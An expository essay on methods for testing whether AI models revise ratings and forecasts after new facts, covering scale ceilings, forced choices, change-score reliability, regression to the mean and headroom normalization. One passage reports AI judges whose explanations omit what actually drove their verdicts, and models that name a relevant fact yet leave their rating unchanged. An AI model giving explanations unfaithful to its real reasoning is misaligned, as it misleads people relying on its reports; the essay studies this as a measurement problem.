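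Scales centered on zero need particular care. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, the choice of scale alone shifted a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points on the 1-to-7 range. Most of this variation came from the −3 to 3 scale, on which models rated sentences as more toxic than people did. Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that models read zero as "neutral" when it was meant as the midpoint between no toxicity and extreme toxicity.

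### Lenient ratings and rating several cases together

Models may also underuse one end of a scale. Rilke and Sliwka (2026), in *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of about 500 large American companies from 1 to 5 and to give the worst 20% a 1. It gave a 1 to only 0.2%, or about one person, and a 2 to 3.4%. A rating of 3 can fall two points after bad news, but a model that so rarely gives a 1 or 2 might not lower it at all.

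Rating several people together spread the ratings out, but the model still gave a 1 to only 0.8% of chief executives when it rated five in one prompt. Joint rating also raised the average rating for chief executives but lowered it for job applications, which Rilke and Sliwka had generated at five levels of quality. When the model rated applications in groups of five, it came close to the requested 20% in each category.

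In a third study, GPT-5-mini rated workers on a typing task. The prompt gave the average and spread of all workers' results, and the model sorted workers into the five categories about as instructed, even when it saw one worker at a time. This suggests a tester can keep baselines away from the endpoints by telling the model how typical cases are distributed, at least when there is an objective measure. For moral judgments, there may be no such distribution to supply.

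If a tester uses joint rating, the other cases in the prompt must stay the same before and after the new fact. Otherwise, a change in those cases could move the rating by itself.

### Choosing between two versions of a case

In a forced choice, the model gets the case with and without the new fact and picks the worse version. The answer does not depend on where either version falls on a rating scale, so a model that rates both at 7 can still choose between them.

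In *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026) tested AI judges of speech quality on recordings they had made 6 decibels louder but otherwise left unchanged. One judge, SQ-LLM, rates recordings in whole numbers from 1 to 5, and its average rating changed by 0.000. When the same judge compared the two versions directly, its preference for the louder one was 0.591, where 0.5 means no preference and a tie counts as half. Huo and colleagues attribute the difference to the whole-number scale, which is too coarse to show a slight preference. This can happen anywhere on a coarse scale, but the problem is worst at the endpoints.

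Another judge, UniSRM, showed a larger gap between ratings and paired comparisons. Its ratings barely changed when the researchers added a second of silence to each end of a recording, but in paired comparisons its preference for the padded version was only 0.069.

Ratings and choices also differ when language models judge text. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) found that Llama-3.1-70B's separate scores conflicted with its paired choices on 23% of pairs. This figure includes pairs where the model gave both texts the same score but preferred one when comparing them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), a judge scoring from 0 to 100 used only about 20 values and gave 67% of pairs identical scores. When it compared texts directly, it nearly always preferred one, even though it could declare a tie.

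This sensitivity can also lead to mistakes. Loudness is not speech quality, so SQ-LLM's unchanged ratings were correct and its preference was a mistake. When two versions are placed side by side, the model may treat a difference as important only because the comparison draws attention to it. A tester who uses forced choices should offer a tie and include pairs in which the added fact is irrelevant to the judgment.

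The order of the versions also matters. When Huo and colleagues compared plain sentences with wordier ones, one judge chose the second recording in 92% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. They presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results. Where token probabilities are available, averaging them across the two orders before picking a winner works better. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that Llama-3.1-8B reached 73% accuracy on one benchmark this way, compared with 57% when they picked a winner in each order and then combined the verdicts.

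A forced choice can also hit a ceiling. If a model always says that the version with the injured cyclist is worse, its preference is 100% whether it considers that version slightly worse or far worse. To get some information about the size of the difference, the tester can ask the model to compare each version with the same series of reference cases, from minor to extremely serious, and count how many more of those cases it ranks below the version with the injury.

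Finally, choosing between two versions differs somewhat from updating, because the model never has to revise an answer it has already given. A model that keeps its first answer when given new facts could rank the two versions correctly every time and still fail a judgment-update test.

### Asking directly what the fact does

As in the EvolveCast study of forecasts, the tester can also ask directly whether the injury makes the act more wrong, less wrong or neither.

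Researchers have used this kind of question to study defeasible inference, which is reasoning whose conclusions may have to change when new information arrives. In *Thinking Like a Skeptic*, Rudinger and colleagues (2020) built a dataset in which each item has a premise, a hypothesis and an added fact. The fact is a strengthener if learning it would make a person find the hypothesis more likely, and a weakener if it would make them find it less likely. Suppose the premise is that a man is carrying a suitcase through a railway station, and the hypothesis is that he is about to travel. "He is holding a ticket" is a strengthener, and "He works in the lost-property office" is a weakener.

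These labels describe a change and do not require a starting probability, so they have no ceiling or floor. A judgment-update test should also offer "neither", because with only two labels a model has to assign a direction even to a fact it considers irrelevant.

The direct question is easier than the task it replaces because it identifies the fact that matters, so a model no longer has to find that fact in a long description. This partly explains why the models in EvolveCast did better on the direct question.

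A more basic objection to the direct question is that a model may recognize that a fact is relevant without acting on it. It might correctly answer that the injury makes the act worse and then repeat its old rating, even when the scale left room to change it. Someone who relies on the model's verdict to make decisions gets little help from a correct answer that the verdict doesn't reflect.

Huo and colleagues did not ask the direct question, but their study of speech judges shows that a judge's explanation can fail to reflect what influenced its verdict. UniSRM preferred louder recordings, yet none of the explanations they examined used words such as "loud" or "volume". The researchers also tested recordings that repeated the same sentence. When the judge's explanation mentioned the repetition, the repeated version lost 81% of the time with UniSRM and 17% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini may have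 considered repetition unimportant for speech quality, but the difference shows that a judge's mention of a feature is a poor guide to its verdict.

A tester can measure the gap between a model's direct answers and its ratings on items where the ratings have plenty of room to move. The tester asks the direct question and collects the two ratings in separate conversations, so the answers don't influence each other, then counts how often the rating moves in the direction the model gave. If it nearly always does, the direct answers are reasonable evidence about the same model's infeasible items. If it often does not, the direct answers show only that the model can recognize which facts matter.

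## How noise and baseline position distort change scores

A change score is the difference between two answers, and both contain noise. The noise makes change scores less reliable than the answers. It also makes answers that start high tend to fall and answers that start low tend to rise, even when the new facts have no effect. A ceiling can produce a similar pattern without any noise, so a tester who sees this pattern has to work out whether noise or the ceiling caused it.

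### The reliability of a change score

The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that reflects real differences and not noise. When a tester studies one model, these are differences between items. Suppose that the baselines and the second answers have the same variance *V* and the same reliability *r*, that they correlate at *c* across items, and that their noise is independent. The reliability of the change score then follows in three steps:

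1. The variance of the change score is *V* + *V* − 2*cV*, or 2*V*(1 − *c*).
2. Each answer contributes noise with a variance of *V*(1 − *r*), which makes 2*V*(1 − *r*) for the two together.
3. Subtracting the noise leaves 2*V*(*r* − *c*) for real differences in change. Dividing this by the total gives a reliability of (*r* − *c*)/(1 − *c*).

With *r* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.8, the result is 0.1/0.2, or 0.5. Noise makes up a tenth of the variance in each answer but half of the variance in the change scores. Subtraction removes what the two answers have in common, which is mostly real differences between items, and keeps the noise from both.

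A ceiling can further lower the reliability of change scores by removing real differences in change. Suppose four new facts should raise a model's rating by 0, 1, 2 and 3 points on a 1-to-7 scale. The model gives its usual rating three-quarters of the time and otherwise answers one point higher or lower, so the noise variance is 0.25 per answer.

| | All baselines at 3 | All baselines at 6 |
|---|---|---|
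| Changes without noise | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 1, 1 |
| Variance of these changes | 1.25 | 0.19 |
| Noise variance of the change score | 0.50 | At least 0.25 |
| Reliability | 0.71 | At most 0.43 |

The last column is based on the generous assumption that the ceiling removes all noise from the second answers. Even then, the baselines are still noisy, and the three facts have the same effect although they differ in strength.

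Change scores can be highly reliable and still be a poor measure of updating. If every fact is strong enough to push the rating to 7, the top of the scale, each change score equals the distance from the starting rating to 7. Repeating the test will produce similar scores, but they only measure where the model started.

### The dispute over change scores

Psychologists argued for decades about whether to use change scores. Cronbach and Furby (1970), in *How We Should Measure "Change"*, built on work by the statistician Frederic Lord and concluded that such scores are "rarely useful", however one adjusts them. They objected that a raw gain depends systematically on the error in the first measurement. A person who scores too low on the first test by bad luck will probably appear to improve, so selecting people by raw gain favors those with low first scores. Lord proposed estimating each person's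 true change from both scores, giving less weight to less reliable scores.

But Cronbach and Furby accepted the difference between a group's mean scores before and after as the best estimate of its average change. So their criticism applies much more to a claim that a model updated on one item than to a claim about its mean change over hundreds of items.

Rogosa and Willett's 1983 reply used algebra and a worked example to dispute the "myth" that difference scores are always unreliable, according to Harvard Graduate School of Education's *Selected Papers on the Measurement of Change*. Reliability depends on how much the true changes differ. The course notes *Critique of Difference Scores* derive the extreme case, in which nobody's true score changes, so every observed difference is noise and the reliability is zero. The reliability would also be zero if a model shifted by exactly two points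 on every item, although the mean change would be correct. Low reliability is therefore not evidence that a model fails to update.

Williams and Zimmerman (1996), in *Are Simple Gain Scores Obsolete?*, showed that the textbook case against change scores rests on unfavorable assumptions. When two measurements are equally reliable, their difference is least reliable if their variances are also equal, as the short formula assumes. Textbooks also tended to hold the correlation between the measurements fixed while varying their reliability, although noise reduces both. If the true scores correlate at 0.20, raising the reliability of each measurement from 0.30 to 0.75 raises the reliability of the difference from 0.25 to 0.70.

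Testers of AI models can reduce noise more easily than psychologists because they can ask the same question many times in fresh conversations. In the example with a reliability of 0.5, noise and real differences contribute equally to the variance of the change scores. Averaging four samples for each answer cuts the noise variance to a quarter and raises the reliability to 0.8. Averaging ten raises it to 0.91.

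The formula also assumes that the noise in the two answers is independent. Williams and Zimmerman pointed out that errors shared by both measurements cancel out when one is subtracted from the other, so the difference is more reliable than the formula implies. The two answers probably share errors when a tester asks for the second rating in the same conversation, where the model can see its first answer. But seeing that answer may also make the model less likely to change it, which alters the behavior the tester wants to measure.

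### Why high baselines tend to fall

Suppose a model usually rates an act at 5 but happens to answer 7 the first time. Its second answer will probably be lower, whatever the tester adds in between. This is regression to the mean, and it occurs whenever testers select items for their extreme first answers and those answers are noisy.

Noise in the baseline creates a negative correlation between baseline and change. The change score subtracts the baseline, so a baseline that is one point too high makes the change one point too low. If the true changes are uncorrelated with the true baselines, the fitted slope of change on baseline is −*k*, where *k* is the share of the baseline's variance that is noise. With a reliability of 0.9, *k* is 0.1 and the slope is −0.1.

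Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, note that in the extreme case where the first and second scores are unrelated and have the same variance, the baseline correlates with the change at −0.71. They also describe trials of blood pressure drugs in which patients with the highest initial readings improved most. Researchers concluded that the drugs worked better for these patients, but the pattern disappeared under a more suitable analysis.

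A ceiling can create such a correlation without noise. In *Recovery after stroke*, Hope, Friston and colleagues (2018) simulated patients whose movement scores started anywhere from 0 to 65 on a 66-point scale. Every patient improved by exactly 33 points, but the researchers recorded any score above 66 as 66. Baseline and recorded improvement correlated at −0.90, because a patient who started at 60 could gain only six points. The data falsely suggested that patients recovered in proportion to what they had lost.

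Chong, Wang and Stinear (2023) defended the proportional view in *Proportional Recovery After Stroke*, arguing that noise is usually too small to explain the published correlations. In simulations with true baselines from 0 to 100 and unrelated recovery, random baseline error spanning 50 points produced a correlation of only about −0.2. They also argued that the limit on recovery is largely real, since patients generally don't recover more than they have lost.

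Whether that second argument applies to a judgment-update test depends on the scale. A probability cannot exceed 1, so a good forecaster who starts at 0.95 should be expected to make only small upward revisions. On a moral rating scale, 7 is just the highest label available, and smaller changes near 7 may not reflect how the model responds to facts.

### Oldham's check and Blomqvist's correction

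In 1962, the statistician P. D. Oldham proposed comparing the change with the mean of both answers rather than with the baseline. An unusually high baseline raises that mean but lowers the change, while an unusually high second answer raises both. These effects cancel if the two answers are equally noisy and their errors are independent. Jenkins and Cardei apply this check to their update slopes.

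The covariance between the change and the mean of both answers equals half the difference between the variance of the second answers and that of the baselines. Checking for a relationship between change and the mean therefore shows whether the answers have spread out or drawn together. Chiolero and colleagues report two criticisms of this check. First, it estimates how change relates to the midpoint between the two true values rather than to the baseline. Second, if some items truly change much more than others, the second answers will spread out and the check will show a positive relationship even if change is unrelated to the baseline.

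Blomqvist's correction keeps the original question and removes the effect of noise from the slope. If the true slope is β, noise turns it into β(1 − *k*) − *k*. Solving for β gives

corrected slope = (*b* + *k*)/(1 − *k*),

where *b* is the slope the tester observed. With *b* = −0.1 and *k* = 0.1, the corrected slope is zero, so noise explains the whole pattern.

Chiolero and colleagues compared the methods on simulated data for 500 children whose body mass index rose faster if it started high. Blomqvist's method recovered the true relationship on average, even when growth varied a lot between children, which some critics had expected to be a problem. Oldham's check was wrong in most scenarios.

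But Blomqvist's method needs an accurate value of *k*. If the tester in the example wrongly set *k* to 0.2, the corrected slope would be +0.125, and the model would appear to move more when its baseline was high. A single value of *k* also describes answers on a bounded scale poorly, because a model whose judgment is far beyond the ceiling answers 7 every time, while its answers in the middle of the scale may vary a lot.

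Neither method removes the effect of a ceiling. Model A in the first section had baselines of 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, a constant latent shift of two points and no noise. Its change scores were 2, 2, 2, 1 and 0, which correlate with the baselines at −0.88. Oldham's check still gives a correlation of −0.79, because the ceiling reduces the spread of the second answers. Blomqvist's correction leaves the slope at −0.5, because *k* is zero. A tester who relied on either method would wrongly conclude that Model A responds less to facts about acts it already condemns. Hope and colleagues warn that ceilings confound tests of whether change depends on the baseline.

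### What repeated sampling fixes

Sampling a model's answer to each question several times and averaging the results reduces noise and lets the tester estimate how much remains. The variance of the answers to one question, divided by the number of samples, estimates the noise variance of their average. Dividing that noise variance by the variance of the averages across items gives *k* for Blomqvist's correction.

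Repeating one prompt does not remove the effect of its wording. Using the same wording before and after the new fact cancels much of that effect in the change score, but the result may hold only for that wording.

Taking more samples does not remove a ceiling effect. If a model answers 7, the top of the scale, in a thousand samples before the new fact and a thousand after it, the tester has a precise estimate of zero change on the recorded scale, but the latent judgment could still have moved from 7.5 to 9.

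### Separate samples for classifying and scoring

Regression to the mean also affects the procedure for setting aside infeasible items. Suppose a model answers 6 half the time and 7 half the time on each of 100 items. The tester takes one baseline sample per item, adds facts that should raise the rating, and asks again, but the facts have no effect on how the model answers.

| | First sample was 6 | First sample was 7 |
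|---|---|---|
| Items, on average | 50 | 50 |
| Mean second answer | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Change from the first sample | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Change from a fresh baseline sample | 0 | 0 |

If the tester drops the items that started at 7 and scores the rest, a model that ignored the new facts appears to have moved half a point in the expected direction. This happens because the remaining items are those whose baseline happened to be low, and their second answers returned to the usual average.

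A fresh baseline sample solves this, because the random variation that put an item in its group does not affect the new sample. The tester classifies each item using one set of baseline answers, then subtracts a second set from the answers given after the new fact. To avoid wasting data, the tester can swap the two sets, repeat the calculation and average the results.

Chiolero and colleagues discuss a related method that uses a repeated first measurement to study how change depends on the baseline. They caution that two measurements taken close together may share errors. Asking a model in fresh conversations makes the random variation between its answers independent, but both sets of answers would still share any effect of the wording. Using different wordings for the two sets reduces this risk.

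Fresh samples do not make the classification accurate. In the example, all 100 items have an average headroom of half a point, yet the tester has labeled half of them infeasible and assigned the rest a headroom of one point. Only more samples per item can correct these errors.

### Reliable change between model versions

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) shows these problems in real data. The study compared older and newer versions of two small open models on 2,000 multiple-choice questions in physics, law, psychology and economics. Each version answered every question ten times. The study measures change between versions rather than updating on new facts, but its change scores have the same form, the difference between a proportion before and a proportion after.

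Cacioli used the Reliable Change Index, which clinical psychologists developed to decide whether a patient has improved by more than measurement error could explain. It divides the change by the standard error of the difference between the two scores, and a result beyond ±1.96 counts as reliable.

The accuracy scores were very reliable, with reliability between 0.966 and 0.996. But Cacioli had to exclude 52% of the questions for the Llama models and 67% for the Qwen models, because both versions had an accuracy of exactly 0 or 1. Scores at these endpoints are far apart and hardly vary, so having many of them can make the scores look extremely reliable while providing little information about change.

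Qwen's overall accuracy rose by only 2.8 percentage points, but Cacioli classified 47% of the 652 remaining questions as reliably improved and 39% as reliably worse. (The Llama figures are harder to use because the paper gives both 426 and 591 as the total number of questions that changed.) Questions with low baselines almost always improved, and those with high baselines mostly got worse. Cacioli attributes this to "regression toward the middle" and notes that a score near the floor can only rise. Cacioli also identifies causes other than regression, since Llama did worse in physics and Qwen did worse in law.

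The exclusion rule probably exaggerates the pattern. It keeps a question that the older version always got wrong only if the newer version got it right at least once, so every such question must show an improvement. Likewise, every question it keeps that the older version always got right must show a decline. The older Qwen model was always right or always wrong on 1,716 questions, and Cacioli excluded 1,348 of them. The other 368, more than half of the 652 questions analyzed, were kept only because their scores had changed. Testers who exclude items should therefore choose them using only the baseline answers.

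The threshold for reliable change is also too low for questions in the middle of the range. Cacioli used one noise estimate for all the questions in a pair, so a difference of two correct answers out of ten counts as reliable. If both versions get a question right half the time, two sets of ten answers will differ by at least that much in about 50% of cases. Cacioli acknowledges that noise varies with difficulty and reports that even more changes counted as reliable with separate estimates for each level of difficulty. That can happen because noise is smaller near the endpoints, but the single threshold is still too low in the middle.

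When Cacioli asked the Llama models each question once at temperature 0, 179 of the 425 questions classified as reliably changed showed no difference, and 83 of the 329 questions that flipped had no reliable change. Cacioli estimates that three samples per question give a reliability of 0.90, but this is the reliability of the accuracy scores. The reliability of the change is (*r* − *c*)/(1 − *c*), which can be much lower.

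### The Martingale Score

When a model's judgments are probabilities, a tester can also check whether the baseline predicts the direction of the change. A rational forecaster who expected to be more confident tomorrow would already be more confident today. The average of the possible later beliefs, weighted by how likely each one is, must therefore equal the present belief, which statisticians call the martingale property.

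A coherent forecaster's expected later probability equals the current one, all the way up to 1 and down to 0. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a probability of 0.95 and sees a 90% chance of news that will raise it to 1 and a 10% chance of news that will lower it to 0.5. The average later belief is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, which is 0.95. Near a ceiling, frequent small rises balance rare large falls, so limited room to rise does not by itself bias the average change.

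*Martingale Score* (He, Shirado and colleagues, 2025) turned this property into a test. The researchers fit a straight line that uses a model's starting belief, called the prior, to predict how that belief will change. The slope of the line is the Martingale Score, which should be zero for a rational reasoner. A positive slope means that high beliefs tend to rise and low ones tend to fall, which the researchers call belief entrenchment.

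The tests covered six models and three subjects: forecasts, contested opinions from an online debate forum, and decisions about whether to accept scientific papers. GPT-4o rated the belief expressed at each step of the models' reasoning on a scale from 0 to 1. With ordinary step-by-step reasoning, the slope was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. The average slope per step was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for contested opinions. When two copies of a model debated a forecast, 12 of 18 slopes were negative, although none differed significantly from zero.

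Noise in the measured prior lowers the slope, as it does for any change score. If the true slope is 0.10 and a tenth of the variance in the measured priors is independent noise, the expected slope is 0.10 × 0.9 − 0.10, or −0.01, which no longer shows the entrenchment. For a slope as small as the forecasting average, noise making up less than 4% of the variance is enough to cancel it.

The effect is especially troublesome near 0 and 1. A measured prior of 1 cannot rise, so any variation in the next measurement appears as a fall, and at 0 it appears as a rise. These extreme priors also have the most influence on the fitted line. Real entrenchment is hard to detect near 1 or 0, because a model that starts at 0.98, for example, can become only 0.02 more confident.

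He and colleagues do not correct for noise in the prior. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.72 to 0.88 with those of two people and three other models, so they probably contain some noise. These correlations do not give *k* directly, because GPT-4o rated both the earlier and the later belief, and any error common to both cancels out. Independent noise would lower the slopes, so it cannot explain why so many were positive, but it could explain some of the slopes near zero in the debates. Those slopes are therefore weak evidence that debating prevents entrenchment.

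The score has two further limits. First, a model that ignores all evidence never changes its belief, so its slope is exactly zero, the same as a rational model's. Second, the martingale property applies to the evidence a forecaster should expect to see, but a tester may choose facts differently. Suppose half the added facts multiply the odds by four and half divide them by four, whatever the prior. From 0.95, a rational model moves to 0.987 or 0.826, an average fall of 0.043. From 0.05, it rises by 0.043 on average. Its slope between these two priors is about −0.10, although every update is correct.

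When the score fits the test, a second measurement of the prior can remove the negative slope that noise creates. The tester uses one set of samples to predict the change and the other to calculate it, so independent errors in the two sets no longer produce a correlation. In the example with a true slope of 0.10 and 10% noise, the expected slope becomes 0.09 instead of −0.01.

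## Rescaling change by headroom or by log-odds

Mean change makes a model that starts near an endpoint look less responsive than it is. Testers can try to correct for this by dividing each change by the headroom, or by measuring the change in log-odds, which have no endpoints, instead of in probability. Both methods assume something about how a correct update depends on the baseline, and a wrong assumption can distort a comparison that was accurate before.

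### Dividing by headroom

Physics teachers faced a similar problem when they compared courses whose students began with different amounts of knowledge. In *Lessons From the Physics-Education Reform Effort*, the physicist Richard Hake calculates a class's normalized gain by dividing its average gain by the largest gain it could have made. A class whose average rises from 44% to 63% gains 19 of a possible 56 points, so its normalized gain is 19/56, or 0.34. For one item in a judgment-update test, the normalized gain is the change in the expected direction divided by the headroom.

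Models A and B, the two invented models whose latent judgments both rise by two points, get these scores:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Baselines | 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 6, 6, 7, 7, 7 |
| Change scores | 2, 2, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Headroom | 4, 3, 2, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| Normalized gains | 0.50, 0.67, 1, 1, undefined | 1, 1, and three undefined |
| Average of the defined gains | 0.79 | 1.00 |

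Model A looked three and a half times as responsive as Model B on mean change, but Model B looks about a quarter more responsive than Model A on normalized gain. Both rankings are wrong, because the two models respond equally.

The ceiling inflates the normalized gain because, when a latent shift is larger than the headroom, the answer stops at the endpoint and the gain is exactly 1, whether the latent judgment rose by one point or by ten. A model that often starts near the ceiling therefore gets many perfect scores. *Dynamic Models of Learning and Education Measurement* (2007) presents a related property as an advantage, since a student with little left to learn can still earn a high normalized gain. That makes sense for an exam on which 100% means knowing everything covered, but it makes less sense for a moral rating.

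Dividing by headroom can also create a difference between models when the scale's endpoints have not distorted the raw changes. If mitigating facts lower both models' latent judgments by two points, both mean changes are exactly −2, matching the latent change. But Model B starts higher and so has more room to fall, which makes its normalized gains average 0.36, compared with 0.58 for Model A. On the rescaled scores, Model A would appear to respond 1.6 times as strongly as Model B.

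Normalized gain compares two models fairly only if a fact of a given strength closes a fixed share of the distance to the ceiling. On a scale with a maximum of 7, a fact that moves one model's rating from 3 to 5 should then move another's from 6 to 6.5. If the fact instead adds the same number of points wherever the model starts, the raw change is the better measure, at least on items with enough room below the ceiling.

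### Small headroom and unstable scores

Dividing by a small headroom magnifies noise. In the earlier example, a model answers 7 in 18 of 20 baseline samples and has a headroom of 0.1 points. One changed answer is then enough to move its normalized gain from 0 to 0.5, if it answers 7 in 19 of 20 samples, or to −0.5, if it answers 7 in 17.

Normalized gain has an upper limit of 1 but no lower limit, so losses can produce extreme values. *A comparison of Hake's g and Cohen's d for analyzing gains* (2016) lists this among the known defects of normalized gain for individual students, along with a value of minus infinity when a perfect first score is followed by a lower one. If both scores are perfect, the result is 0/0, which is undefined.

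*Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* (2019) describes a fix by Marx and Cummings called normalized change. It divides a gain by the distance to the top of the scale and a loss by the distance to the bottom, and it drops students who score at the same endpoint twice. This keeps every score between −1 and 1, but it introduces a bias. If a model ignores every fact and answers 6 or 7 with equal probability on a 1-to-7 scale, a chance rise from 6 to 7 scores +1, while a chance fall from 7 to 6 scores only −1/6. After dropping the items that stayed at 7, the tester would find an average normalized change of +0.28, even though the model never updates.

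A better solution is to average before dividing. *Best Practices for Administering Concept Inventories* (2014) distinguishes the "gain of averages", which is Hake's official definition, from the "average of gains", which many researchers use. The gain of averages is the total change over all items divided by the total headroom. For the model that ignores every fact, it is zero on average, which is the correct result. *From Intuition to Understanding* (2025), a study of students learning physics with AI peers, uses this version because a class's average first score is almost never close to perfect. In a judgment-update test, the average first score can be close to the ceiling if a model condemns nearly every act.

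The ceiling still inflates scores when changes and headroom are averaged before dividing. Model A's total change is 7 out of a total headroom of 10, or 0.70, and Model B's is 2 out of 2, or 1.

The two versions differ when the gain depends on the baseline, so a tester should also look at the gain at each baseline separately. *A Framework for Characterizing Learning Contributions Across the Initial-Achievement Spectrum* (Zu, 2026) shows that the two versions agree among students with the same first score. Model A's gains are 0.50 from a baseline of 3, 0.67 from 4, and 1 from both 5 and 6. When the gain is 1 at several baselines just below the endpoint, the scale may have cut some shifts short.

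The same breakdown can mislead if the baselines are noisy. Zu cites work by Navarrete and collaborators showing that errors in the first score can make normalized gain appear to depend on that score, even if students at every level learn at the same rate. Physics researchers have also disagreed about whether normalized gain favors students who start high. *Content Sequencing and its Impact on Student Learning in Electromagnetism* recounts a reply by Coletta and colleagues that such findings can mislead if researchers leave out other causes of learning, such as scientific reasoning ability. A judgment-update test has a similar problem if the facts added to high-baseline items happen to be stronger than those added to other items.

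### A headroom correction for forecasts

Jenkins and Cardei apply these ideas to AI models in the most detail. Their main test used 40 yes-or-no questions from the prediction market Manifold that all resolved after the models' training data ended. They divide each model's update slope by the slope's upper limit, which is 0.4 times the headroom, and call the result utilization. GPT-5 started at 0.500, so its limit was 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20. Its measured slope was 0.069, so its utilization was about 35%.

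The test used two sets of evidence, both written by a language model. When writing the first set, the model had access to each event's outcome but was instructed not to reveal it. It did not have access to the outcomes when writing the second set.

| Model | Average baseline | Slope, writer knew | Utilization, writer knew | Slope, writer did not know | Utilization, writer did not know |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
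| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.577 | 0.049 | 0.29 | 0.003 | 0.02 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.510 | 0.058 | 0.30 | 0.025 | 0.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.523 | 0.079 | 0.41 | 0.022 | 0.11 |
| GPT-4o | 0.533 | 0.066 | 0.35 | 0.010 | 0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 0.500 | 0.069 | 0.35 | 0.025 | 0.13 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.502 | 0.080 | 0.40 | 0.015 | 0.08 |
| o3 | 0.507 | 0.053 | 0.27 | 0.016 | 0.08 |

The choice of writer mattered far more than the correction for headroom. From a start of about 0.52, the average forecast rose to 0.687 when the writer knew the outcome and to only 0.566 when it did not. Average utilization was four times as high with the informed writer, and the least responsive model with that writer scored above the most responsive model with the uninformed one. A search found explicit hints about the outcome in only 1.67% of cases. The informed writer may have selected evidence that pointed toward the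 truth, or the uninformed writer may have produced weaker evidence. Jenkins and Cardei could not separate these explanations, but in either case a tester should keep the outcome from whoever writes the facts.

Dividing by headroom changed little because the models' headroom was similar, between 0.42 and 0.50. With the informed writer, the correction swapped only three pairs of neighboring models in the ranking. No model used more than 41% of its limit, so the ceiling did not directly lower the average slopes.

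Jenkins and Cardei also asked whether models with higher baselines changed less. Baseline and total change correlated at −0.55 across the seven models. The correlation was −0.02 under Oldham's check, which replaces the baseline with the mean of the first and last forecasts. They interpret the difference as a sign that the original correlation arose because the baseline is part of the change score.

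That interpretation is open to question. Noise made up only 4.1% of the variance in the baselines, and correcting for it changed the slope of change on baseline only from −0.582 to −0.564. The near-zero result of Oldham's check means that the models' forecasts were about as spread out at the end as at the start, which can be true even if models with higher baselines actually moved less. Seven models are also too few to settle it. In the published averages for the informed writer, baseline and slope correlate at −0.51 across all seven models but at 0.04 without Claude Haiku 4.5.

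Another way to account for the baseline is to include it in a regression instead of dividing by headroom. Jenkins and Cardei used movement over the first three of the four levels of evidence to predict the final Brier score, which is the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, so lower is better. The coefficient for movement was −0.51 on its own and −1.66 after they controlled for the starting Brier score. Forecasts that start badly have the most room to improve but also tend to finish worse, so the benefit of moving toward the truth looks smaller without the control. The coefficient's increase in size was almost the same with both writers, which makes it the study's most robust result. The relationship is still only predictive, because a forecast that has moved toward the truth by the third level usually stays there at the fourth.

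The relationship between a model's starting accuracy and its slope did not replicate. On the Manifold questions, models with worse starting forecasts had steeper slopes, with a coefficient of +0.131. The coefficient was +0.273 on questions about counts of armed-conflict events but −0.195 on questions from ForecastBench, a forecasting benchmark. Jenkins and Cardei preregistered nine predictions, and the three that failed were all about this relationship. On all three sets, every model moved toward the truth on average, every average slope stayed below its limit, and the choice of question explained much more of the variation in final accuracy than the choice of model. Jenkins and Cardei ran the armed-conflict and ForecastBench sets only with the informed writer.

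There is little evidence that normalizing ranked the models better. Rankings by raw slope agreed with final accuracy at 0.14 and rankings by normalized gain at 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement. Neither figure was distinguishable from chance. When the writer did not know the outcomes, no slope-based score could rank the models.

### Baseline dependence in human panels

Research on people shows why the choice of denominator matters. *The Geometry of Belief Change* (Epstein, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Chicago, reanalyzed 70,514 pairs of answers from 3,427 people in three surveys that had asked the same people the same questions twice. In the largest survey, which closely resembles a judgment-update test, 1,777 Americans rated the accuracy of 36 political statements from 0 to 100, read a fact supporting or refuting each one, and rated the statements again.

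Many people moved their ratings against the evidence, usually away from the nearer end of the scale. After a supporting fact, 80% of ratings that started at 50 or below rose and 16% fell. Of those that started above 50, 48% rose and 41% fell. After a refuting fact, moves against the evidence were more common among ratings that started low.

Epstein then divided each change by the largest change possible from that baseline. Average ratings near the endpoints still moved a larger share of the available distance than those near the middle. Epstein calls this "open-movement bias" and suggests that people are drawn toward the side of the scale with more room.

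But Epstein divides by the distance to the farther endpoint, which is often not the headroom. If a supporting fact raises a rating from 90 to 100, the rating has used all of its headroom, so Hake's formula gives a normalized gain of 1. Epstein's index divides the same 10 points by 90 and gives 0.11. Because its denominator only varies between 50 and 100, the index barely alters how change varies with baseline. When Epstein grouped the answers by baseline, the average raw and normalized changes correlated at about 0.98. The thesis therefore shows that baseline dependence remains after this normalization, but not that it would remain after division by headroom.

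Regression to the mean could also explain more of the pattern than Epstein allows. Epstein argues that with regression alone, the average change would switch from positive to negative at the population mean, about 52.5. The observed switch came between 71 and 76 after supporting facts and between 28 and 33 after refuting facts. But the facts also move the ratings. Suppose that noise makes up 30% of the variance in the baselines, and that supporting facts raise ratings by 6.6 points while refuting facts lower them by the same amount. Regression would then cancel the effect of a supporting fact at a baseline of 74.5 (52.5 + 6.6/0.3) and that of a refuting fact at 30.5 (52.5 − 6.6/0.3). Both values fall within the observed ranges.

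Epstein also shuffled the changes among baseline groups and found that chance could not explain the observed differences. Change therefore depends on the baseline, but regression to the mean would also cause this. To separate regression from a response to evidence, a tester needs a control condition that repeats the question without a new fact, which is easy to add with an AI model. Any baseline dependence in the control cannot be a response to evidence.

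### Log-odds and Bayes' rule

When the answer is a probability, Bayes' rule specifies how much it should move. The odds of a statement are *p*/(1 − *p*), so a probability of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1. The likelihood ratio measures the strength of a new fact. It is the probability of seeing that fact if the statement is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the statement is false. Bayes' rule then gives

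new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.
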